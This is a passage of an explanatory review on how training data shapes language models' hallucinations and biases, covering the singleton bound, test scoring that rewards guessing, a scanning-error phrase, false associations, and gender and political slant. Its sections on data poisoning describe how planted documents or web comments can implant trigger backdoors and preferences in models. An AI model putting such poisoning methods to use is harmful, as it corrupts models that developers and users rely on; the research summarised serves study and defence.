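|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | −70.8% (no force) | 32.9% |
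| 330,000 | 19.4 points | 0.1% | 22.2% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% | 20.0% |

With 10,000 examples the minimum is negative because the allowance for chance is so large, so the proof doesn't show whether a dataset that small is safe. The minimum rises above zero at around 330,000 examples and reaches 18.9%, close to 20%, at a billion. N counts statements of birthdays, not pages or tokens, so a corpus of several trillion tokens could still fall well short of the last row.

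Kalai and colleagues explain the result informally by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. In the formal definition, though, the 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose a million examples mention 200,000 people once each and 50,000 better-known people 16 times each. Those who appear once are then 80% of the people but only 20% of the examples, and the bound uses the 20%. The error rate is also an average over questions, and it assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the corpus mentions them. Users who mostly ask about obscure people should see a higher error rate.

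A bigger corpus may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, a roughly constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection gets. Each new batch of web pages repeats old facts and adds others recorded nowhere else, such as those in the minutes of a local meeting.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, while a model that abstains scores nothing. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

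"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues use OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to compare two of the company's small models from 2025. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. A ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

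The remedy they propose is to charge for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose λ points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

points from answering. This is above zero when p/(1−p) is greater than λ. To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t, the penalty has to be

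$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The formula gives a penalty of 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. The paper gives 2 for 75%, which seems to be a mistake, since 2 is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. A threshold of zero gives no penalty, as in ordinary scoring.

With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred SimpleQA questions and o4-mini −51. Neither model was told about a penalty, however, and Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold, as some school exams announce negative marking. Without a stated threshold, the choice of penalty decides which model wins, because harsher penalties favor models that are more cautious about answering. If the threshold is stated, a single model could do best at every threshold by adjusting when it abstains. They also want stated thresholds built into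 the main tests, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside hundreds that reward guessing.

The argument about incentives has less support than the theorem. Tests don't alter a model's weights, but they matter if developers choose training methods by their test scores, or if reinforcement learning scores answers the same way, as the mathematics rule for Olmo 3 did. The SimpleQA comparison fits the argument but doesn't establish that scoring is the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways. It does show that a developer can cut false answers by about two thirds while losing two points of accuracy. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, since a model that searches and finds nothing still does better on most tests by guessing.

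### How well the theory holds up

Several of the assumptions are false for real corpora, because web text contains errors and people state the same fact in many ways. Kalai and colleagues argue that both should raise the error rate, in which case the bound still holds as a minimum. False statements in the corpus are a separate cause of hallucination, supported by separate evidence.

A more delicate assumption in the 2024 version is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. On its own, this gives a bound that weakens as the corpus grows until it rules nothing out, which might suggest that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala avoided this by adding the assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the second assumption. They measure how much probability a model gives to statements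 outside its training data, and show that a model that produces new statements will, with high probability, produce false ones at a rate that more data alone can't reduce to zero.

The first assumption is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for science, where existing knowledge makes some untested ideas more promising than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumptions, a model can say almost nothing that is both new and true. They add a "frontier" of plausible unseen statements. If each has an even chance of being true, the model should make one discovery for every hallucination on the frontier. They trained open-weight models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the share of training facts that appeared only once. Models trained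 with a larger share of these facts gave more correct new answers. So in these fields, a developer who removed rare facts to reduce hallucination would probably also lose discoveries.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound most directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which Kalai and Vempala reviewed. They first trained very simple models on 10,000 film records each. The models predicted each item in a record (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) from the item before it. As the share of records that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows hallucination to rise only half as fast as the singleton rate here because miscalibration also rose.

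Next they fine-tuned four small models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. To test the miscalibration term, they deliberately made the smallest T5 model overconfident by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Hallucination fell by about 40%, although the singleton rate did not change. Accuracy then held steady, while a model trained without the repeats kept improving slowly.

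That matches the theory's prediction for a miscalibrated model, but the GPT-2 results are mixed. Repeating examples late in training made those models hallucinate more, and repeating them early reduced hallucination by only 8–10%. Of the two kinds of model, GPT-2 is more similar to today's chatbots. These results don't contradict the theory, under which a miscalibrated model may make fewer errors than a calibrated one but won't necessarily do so. They do suggest that making a model overconfident is an unreliable way to reduce hallucination.

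### Facts that are in the corpus but rare

The memorizing model in the proof retains any fact after a single example. Real models don't, so frequency matters even for facts that are in the corpus.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) showed this for an earlier generation of models. For each question in several trivia tests, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. Accuracy rose with this count in models of up to 176 billion weights, and the researchers report both correlational and causal evidence for the link. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the pretraining data. Accuracy depended less on the count when the model could look up documents.

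A year later, *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same decline from popular to obscure subjects in GPT-4 and Llama 2. But most facts about a famous person can still be rare, and GPT-4 correctly answered only 48% of general questions about the most popular group of subjects and only 16% of those about the most popular academics.

These accuracy figures are years out of date, but the difference between arbitrary and systematic facts still shows up in newer models. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models with programming requests they should refuse, either because theory rules them out or because they rely on software packages that sound real but don't exist. On the theoretical requests, the hallucination rate fell from 84% in models with up to 7 billion weights to 32% in those with at least 80 billion. On the requests with invented packages, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work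 out from general principles that a program is impossible, but it needs memory or a search to tell whether a package with a plausible name exists. Size may not be the whole reason for the improvement, since two models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family that differ mainly in size had the same overall rate of 46%.

Kalai and Vempala had already noticed such a gap between their theorem and model behavior. A published article usually appears in many places, including its authors' CVs and several indexes, so the singleton bound gives no reason to expect models to make up references. But early chatbots were notorious for doing so. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, because a model has to store a great deal besides article titles.

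### When a familiar name sets off a guess

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a likely mechanism for why an assistant that has learned to abstain declines questions about some people but answers questions about others. It traces patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the pattern that leads to declining a question is active by default. A familiar name activates other patterns, which suppress this default. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. It declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it had no information on. When the researchers artificially activated the patterns for a known name, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

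The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Recognizing his name was enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall a correct title.

If other models work similarly, the riskiest questions are about people whose names are common in the corpus but for whom the particular fact is rare or missing, rather than about complete unknowns. Adam Kalai, whose birthday DeepSeek-V3 got wrong three times, may well be one of these people. He is a computer scientist with many published papers, but few people have a reason to write down his birthday. However, the evidence comes from a small number of prompts to one model, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek-V3 has the same mechanism.

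### What counts of facts would add

One can explain without seeing a corpus why a base model invents birthdays but matches its brackets correctly, and why scoring by accuracy alone favours an assistant that guesses. Working out how often a particular model should hallucinate requires the corpus, because the singleton rate is counted from it. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the minimum hallucination rate that the theorem guarantees for most commercial models.

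Even with an open corpus, counting how often a fact appears takes some care. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) looks up short phrases from prompts and answers in RedPajama, a public training corpus, and uses their frequencies to help predict hallucinations. But phrases are much easier to count than facts. "Born on 3 July" may appear thousands of times without referring to the right person, and a page may give someone's birthday in words that the search misses. Training can also repeat the same page. Olmo 3 could train on a high-quality page up to seven times, which should help it remember a birthday on that page. If the birthday appears on no other page, it is still a singleton when estimating what the corpus lacks, because the repeats are not independent sources.

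When a model gets someone's birthday wrong, counting how often the correct birthday appears in the training data narrows down the cause. If it never appears, the model had nothing to learn from and must have guessed. If it appears once or twice, the model probably failed to retain it. Counting the person's name separately would show whether familiarity with the name could have kept the model from abstaining.

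Rarity is a poor explanation for an error when the right answer appears hundreds of times in the training data. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives examples of such errors. Each of its 2,925 questions described one of two similar scientists, included a fact that ruled out the other, and asked which of them the description fitted. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of the failures, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts one at a time. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues more generally that frequency studies explain which facts a model is likely to store, but not why it then picks the wrong name in a more complicated question.

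The number of times a fact appears also doesn't determine which wrong answer a model gives instead. In the theorem, all 364 wrong birthdays are equally good guesses. But DeepSeek-V3's third answer was 1 January, which databases often use as a placeholder for a missing date, so the model may have been more likely to give it than most other wrong dates. Checking this would require counting how often the wrong dates appear in the corpus, as well as the right one.

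## How false text and misleading associations are learned

A model can also state a falsehood because its training text contained one. A well-known example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that several language models have produced although no such technique exists. In bacteriology, "vegetative" describes a growing cell, as opposed to a dormant spore.

### A nonsense phrase with two origins

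Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about errors and fraud in research, reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper in 2022. He told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, and Magazinov found more examples, mostly by authors in Iran. Magazinov suspected that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" appears in the left column beside "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page would join them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, point to this fault in digitized copies of two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*.

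The Iranian papers probably have a different explanation. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Snoswell and colleagues attribute the word "vegetative" in the English captions and abstracts of papers from 2017 and 2019 to a translation error. One publisher's correction to another paper changed "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy", which supports this explanation. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in one of its journals as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

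Two unrelated accidents seem to have produced the same phrase. Anyone can check the scans and the Farsi spelling. The Iranian authors or their translation software probably confused these two words, but this is an inference. The earliest of these papers can't have got the phrase from GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

### Which models learned the phrase

Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the 1950s papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model, did not. In a GPT-3.5 model, the 17 most likely completions all produced the phrase and were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

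These results are good evidence that the later models had learned the phrase, and that it entered OpenAI's models between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but they don't identify the source. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the "most likely vector". Common Crawl supplied most of GPT-3's training text, whereas GPT-2 was trained on pages linked from Reddit, and BERT on Wikipedia and books. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, the researchers could make this connection only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper.

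But GPT-3 also has over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, so it may have retained a phrase that a smaller model would have lost. It also trained on other new sources, including large collections of books. Searching Common Crawl's snapshots from before 2020 would show whether they contained the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues don't report such a search, and they point out that few researchers outside large technology companies have the computing power for one.

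The choice of prompts also matters, because a model that correctly continues a badly scanned paper may only be remembering that paper, and might never suggest the technique to a student who asks how to photograph a cell. The tests also don't show that chatbots put the phrase into later papers. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, as one would expect if authors were writing with language models, but Google Scholar listed only 22 papers containing it in April 2025, and further mistranslations could account for some of them.

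Nobody seems to have published the same test on models newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The results would be harder to interpret because many web articles now explain the mistake, and a new model could have learned the phrase from them. Deleting every page that contains the phrase would also remove these explanations.

Some errors that look similar may not come from training. Freethink also mentions the Google AI feature that recommended putting glue on pizza, advice that the news site 404 Media traced to a Reddit joke. That feature summarizes search results, so it may well have found the joke when the user asked the question.

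### How much planted text it takes

Nobody has removed "vegetative electron microscopy" from GPT-3's corpus and retrained the model, so the cause of the error remains unproven. Researchers can test cause and effect by adding text to a corpus and comparing a model trained on it with one trained on the original corpus. They mostly do this to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text on purpose, but the experiments also indicate how easily models could learn accidental errors.

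*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to give models several kinds of unwanted behavior, such as favoring a planted claim or producing gibberish on cue. The gibberish effect needed only 0.001%. Most of these effects survived post-training, except for an attempt to make models comply with harmful requests.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and found that an attacker did not need to plant more documents to influence larger models, even though the same number was a smaller percentage of their training text. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250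 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that the clean text has no examples of what should normally follow an unusual trigger phrase. A false claim about a famous person would have to compete with thousands of correct statements, while one about an obscure scientist might have almost none to compete with. So 250 documents isn't a general figure for how many pages it takes to make a model repeat a falsehood.

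Even for one kind of planted text, the number may not be constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to planted text changes during training and with model size. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text only, a planted tendency to switch from English to German gradually weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the planted text, but they had too few cases to find a pattern.

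### From web comments to a model's preferences

In these experiments, the researchers put the planted text straight into the training data. A page on the real web first has to get through the crawler and the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text in a public comment section would make it into a corpus. They replaced comments in stored copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the tools that prepared Olmo 3's data.

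Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The replaced comments survived text extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate that 0.13% of crawled pages could carry planted comments into the corpus. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data.

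The estimate may be too high because many sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't show. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser. Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%, so a commenter's honest mistake is at least as likely to reach the corpus as propaganda.

Graf and colleagues also tested what happens when a model rewrites web pages to make synthetic training data. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. This makes sense, since a rewriting model should preserve a page's meaning, including any false claims. Governments can also get their claims into a corpus openly, by publishing a lot of text.

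Graf and colleagues planted text in pretraining data that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and trained models from scratch. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained on clean text did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points when planted text made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, before and after supervised fine-tuning on clean examples.

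| Model size (weights) | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | Fine-tuned, 0.001% planted | Fine-tuned, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the lower rate, the effect on base models grows with model size. This fits the finding that the amount of planted text matters more than its share, because the largest model trained on 20 times as many tokens as the smallest, and so on 20 times as much planted text. At the higher rate, the effect is about 20 points at every size, perhaps because even the smallest model trained on enough planted text to produce it.

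Fine-tuning removed much of the preference, especially in the larger models. At the higher rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. At the lower rate, the largest kept about 20%. This is more encouraging than the 2024 finding that most effects persist. However, the largest model tested has only 1.3 billion weights, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger. The scores also don't show whether fine-tuning erased the preference or only made it less likely to appear in the chat format.

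### Errors that no document states

True text can also teach a model misleading associations. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Olmo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. A passage described a successful singer who was born in New York and had never watched *The Lion King*, and ended with "El", the start of his name. The model continued with "Elton John", who wrote songs for the film but was born in England. Elvis Crespo, a singer born in New York, would have fitted. If the training text links Elton John's name strongly enough to singers and *The Lion King*, the model can make this error even when nothing in the corpus states that he comes from New York.

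Sun and colleagues call a set of words or word pieces from a prompt a subsequence if they keep their original order, even with gaps between them. They measure how strongly a subsequence s is associated with an output o as

$$\Psi(o,s)=\log\frac{P(o \text{ appears in the output}\mid s \text{ is in the prompt})}{P(o \text{ appears in the output})}$$

If a model names Elton John in 1 in 1,000 answers overall, but in 1 in 50 when the prompt contains "Lion King", the association is log 20, or about 3. An association of zero means the words make no difference.

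If the subsequences act independently, the log probability of an answer is its usual log probability plus the associations from every subsequence in the prompt. When two answers are about equally common overall, the wrong one is more likely if its associations have a higher total, and a single strong association can be enough. When both totals are close to zero, the choice is nearly random, as happens with rare facts such as those in the singleton bound. Independence is a strong assumption, since "Lion" and "King" tend to occur together. Sun and colleagues present this part of the argument as an intuition, not a proof.

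They also explain why training doesn't correct the misleading association. In a simplified version of the architecture, the largest adjustment that training can make to an association depends on how often the subsequence occurs in the corpus, multiplied by how far the model's prediction is from the true frequency. A rare subsequence therefore produces only small adjustments, even when the prediction is badly wrong. The model learns to associate Elton John with *The Lion King* long before it learns where Elvis Crespo was born.

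### Tracing a wrong answer to words in the prompt

To find which words trigger a false answer, Sun and colleagues make 512 altered copies of the prompt, replacing random words with related ones. They run the model on each copy and calculate how strongly each word is associated with the false answer. They keep the 20 highest-scoring words, try adding each of the other words in the prompt, keep the best 20 combinations, and repeat. To check the result, they put the chosen words into new prompts, fill the gaps with random words or text from other models, and count how often the same falsehood appears.

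In one test, researchers asked GPT-4o to summarize a paper, giving it only the paper's web address. The model instead described a much more famous paper about a training method called Adam. The tracing procedure picked out fragments of the address. When the researchers surrounded similar fragments with nonsense, the model still answered with the Adam paper.

They then tested the method on false answers that a program could identify, including invented software packages, wrong references and errors about US senators. At half the length of the original prompt, the words the method chose reproduced the falsehood 46.5% of the time in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The best of the standard methods, which score each word's influence within the original prompt, did so 19.8% of the time. For Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. The test somewhat favors the new method, which searches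 for words that reproduce the error, because that is exactly what the test measures.

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) compared subsequence tracing with other methods on four small models. The prompts each contained a word that settled an ambiguity, such as "river" before "bank", and a language model graded how well each method explained the outcome. Subsequence tracing scored 0.56, compared with 0.23 to 0.37 for the standard methods, 0.59 for causal tracing and 0.71 for the paper's own method, which follows the model's internal activity layer by layer. Results from that method also suggest that words which often occur together in training can pull a model away from the meaning in the prompt.

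Sun and colleagues could check the link to training data more directly in Olmo-7B, because its training corpus, Dolma, is public. They counted how many of the documents containing the trigger words also contained the false answer, and compared this share with how often the trigger words led the model to produce the falsehood. The correlation was 0.72, so the share accounts for about half of the variation. This strongly supports the idea that these errors reflect the corpus. But a document can contain both the trigger words and the false answer without linking them or saying anything false, and a correlation can't show that removing those documents would remove the error.

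### False links in models trained from scratch

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* by training small models from scratch on artificial data in which they knew every fact. The data describe a network of points with one-way links between some of them. Each training example gives a starting point, a destination and a shortest route between them. If the model writes a link that isn't in the network, it can't have copied that link from an example.

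With networks of 1,000 points arranged in clusters, the models became almost perfect and then got worse as training continued. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98% with 10 clusters, and from 97% to 85% with 50. The most common mistake was to jump to a point three steps away. The models tended to skip the poorly connected points that bridge two clusters and move directly to well-connected ones.

Dai and colleagues call this path compression. Suppose the points are people and the links show who works for whom. If many examples contain the route from David to John to Kim, David and Kim often appear close together, and the model may start to treat David as working directly for Kim. Every example is true, but the model has treated names that occur together as directly linked. Adding layers didn't prevent this, and the same decline appeared in designs based on Llama 2, Qwen 2 and Mixtral.

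The researchers found a similar pattern with ordinary language. They used one of Google's Gemini models to turn routes through a network of 500 invented people into short stories about friends and colleagues, then trained new models on the stories. These models preserved the most steps of the original routes early in training. Later they skipped more steps, even though their next-word prediction kept improving and then levelled off, so a developer tracking only that measure would have missed the problem.

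It is unclear how much path compression occurs in commercial models. In the experiments with 1,000 points, each unit on the researchers' training scale was seven full passes through the data, and most web text gets far less repetition. But popular associations appear in many web documents, which might have a similar effect.

Dai and colleagues found a second kind of error. They gave models a list of permitted links from a ten-point network and asked for a route that used only those. Early in training, the models often used links that existed in the full network but were missing from the list. Models trained on 20% of the available examples gradually learned to follow the list, but those trained on 0.1% kept making the error however long they trained. A chatbot that ignores a document in its prompt and answers from memory may be making the same mistake.

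Fine-tuning partly repaired the compressed paths. The researchers took a model from three points in its pretraining, when its accuracy was 85%, 75% and 68%, and trained each version further on a smaller set of routes. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by at most about 20 points and sometimes made the most affected version worse. Reinforcement learning was more reliable and raised accuracy by up to about 30 points, because it rewarded the model directly for using links that exist. That reward was easy to calculate for an artificial network, but for real people a developer would first need a trustworthy record of who worked for whom.

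## How slant in the training data shows up in a model's answers

To find out whether a model's bias comes from its training data, researchers usually measure the same slant in both the corpus and the model's output, then compare the two. A few have also changed the training text.

### Gender and occupation in Dolma

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared gender bias in Olmo-7B and its training corpus, Dolma, across 220 occupations. For each occupation, they searched a sample of 100,000 documents for sentences containing both the occupation's name and a gendered word such as "she", "his" or "uncle". Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%. In most occupations, the female share in Dolma was also lower than women's share of those jobs in US labour statistics.

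The researchers then gave Olmo-7B 23 sentence openings about each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and had it continue each one 50 times at each of four randomness settings. They also tested two later versions of the model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after further preference training, and collected over 3 million texts in all. They kept only texts whose gendered words were all male or all female.

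The share of women in each occupation in the base model's texts closely followed the share in its corpus, Dolma. Changing the openings or the randomness made little difference. The model also exaggerated the imbalance, while the two later versions reversed it. The table shows how many percentage points women's share of the model's texts was above or below their share in Dolma.

| Sector | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
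|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −16 | +5 | +24 |
| Installation and repair | −14 | −3 | +7 |
| Construction | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7 | +21 | +51 |
| Life and social science | −5 | +32 | +52 |
| Cleaning | +3 | +11 | +29 |
| **Average over all occupations** | **−9** | **+11** | **+27** |

After preference training, the model overrepresented women in most occupations. Thaler and colleagues' main bias score doesn't show this change of direction because it measures only the average distance from an equal split. Dolma leans towards men and the final model mostly towards women, but both score 0.25. Some of the old stereotype remains, since women's share rose least in repair work and construction.

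The later training data also lean male, so counts of gendered words in them don't explain the reversal. In the fine-tuning examples, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. In the preference training data, the preferred answers leaned male, but the rejected answers leaned further that way. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this contrast pushed the model towards describing women. The prompts may also explain part of the change, because the base model continued sentences while the later versions answered requests to describe a person.

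The base model's 9-point exaggeration may partly come from how the researchers counted. In Dolma they counted gendered words, but in the model's output they counted whole texts and discarded any that mixed genders. If 70% of gendered words were male and each text contained three of them, chosen independently, 93% of the single-gender texts would be male. Real texts tend to be about one person, so the distortion should be much smaller, but it would still make the model appear to exaggerate. The word counts are also crude. "The doctor gave her the results" counts as a mention of a female doctor, and the list of occupations includes "model", "conductor" and "principal", which often don't refer to a person's job.

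If a base model has learned that plumbers are usually men, it must have learned this from its corpus. The correlation also shows that simple word counts predict fairly well what the model learned. As with the trigger words behind Olmo-7B's false answers, the correlation can't show that removing the counted sentences would change the model, since novels, lists of names and news reports could all contain the same pattern.

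### Political leaning in six training sets

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for politics in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They chose the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose corpora are open and don't overlap. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Around 95% were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics.

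The last column of the table gives the correlation between the policy positions in each dataset and those of the model trained on it, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Training data | Model | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (main pretraining) | Olmo 3 base | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Dolmino 3 (midtraining) | Olmo 3 base | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
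| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |
| Fine-tuning examples | Olmo 3 after fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) |
| Preference data | Olmo 3 after preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, and by much more in the post-training data, although those contain less politics overall.

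The ratios depend on the labels, which have errors in both directions. When Ceron and colleagues tested the labelling on news articles that people had already rated, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Most of the errors were left-leaning articles labelled neutral, so the true imbalance could be larger. But the instructions to the labelling models define left and right by US party politics and list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. Estate tax is the tax's ordinary legal name, so a neutral article about inheritance could be mislabelled as left-leaning.

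The researchers also checked the imbalance by looking at which news outlets the documents came from. In the three pretraining datasets with web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents from outlets on the researchers' list. This adds less support than it seems to, because 74 of the 94 listed outlets count as left-leaning, so drawing equally from every outlet would already give 79%.

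Ceron and colleagues don't treat equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents as the correct baseline, and they write of "stances" rather than bias.

To compare the data with the models, they used eight policy issues, including environmental protection, immigration limits and social welfare. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the dataset's position is

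$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents support more environmental protection and 217 oppose it, which gives 0.59. For stricter law and order, the figures are 705 and 919, which give −0.13. The researchers measured the models' positions with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare. They collected 2,160 answers per statement, using different wordings and instructions, and scored the models on the same scale.

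The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven comparisons, including one with the final Olmo 3 Instruct model. Both the data and the models mostly favoured the left-leaning side, and in both this lean was generally weakest on law and order.

These correlations are limited evidence because each rests on only eight points, one per policy issue. At that sample size, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Pythia's 0.66 is not significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. Five of the seven comparisons use versions of Olmo 3, so the seven are not independent tests.

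A bigger problem is that the four pretraining datasets take such similar positions. Their average correlation with each other is 0.96, and RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2 correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, its own training data. Given the last two figures, Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile, which it didn't train on, must be between 0.84 and 0.91. So the result can't show that Falcon 2 got its positions specifically from RefinedWeb. And because Falcon 2's and Pythia's corpora have almost the same pattern of positions, that pattern explains little of the gap between Falcon 2's 0.88 and Pythia's 0.66.

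A better test would use corpora with different political leanings. The four datasets do differ in how strongly they lean to one side on foreign and economic policy, so researchers could check whether the models differ in the same way on those issues. Even then, three models would be a small sample. Ceron and colleagues say their correlations don't show that changing the data would change a model's positions.

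### Chinese state media in web text

OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their training data, so this kind of comparison isn't possible for their models. Waight, Yang and colleagues combined six studies to get around this problem in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They asked whether text that the Chinese government writes or selects makes chatbots more favourable to it.

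The researchers used the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million documents, as a stand-in for training data. They compared it with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier analysis had identified as following government scripts. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A CulturaX document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Research assistants checked pairs above this threshold and found that at least 85% looked copied from each other or from a common source.

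The search found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the search term. Waight and colleagues point out that the matches are 41 times as numerous as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison includes copied state media text but leaves out copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as for state media, the ratio was 12.

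Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked government websites would miss most of them. Most matches shared only some passages with a state article, and the researchers think this is mainly because standard official language has spread across the Chinese internet.

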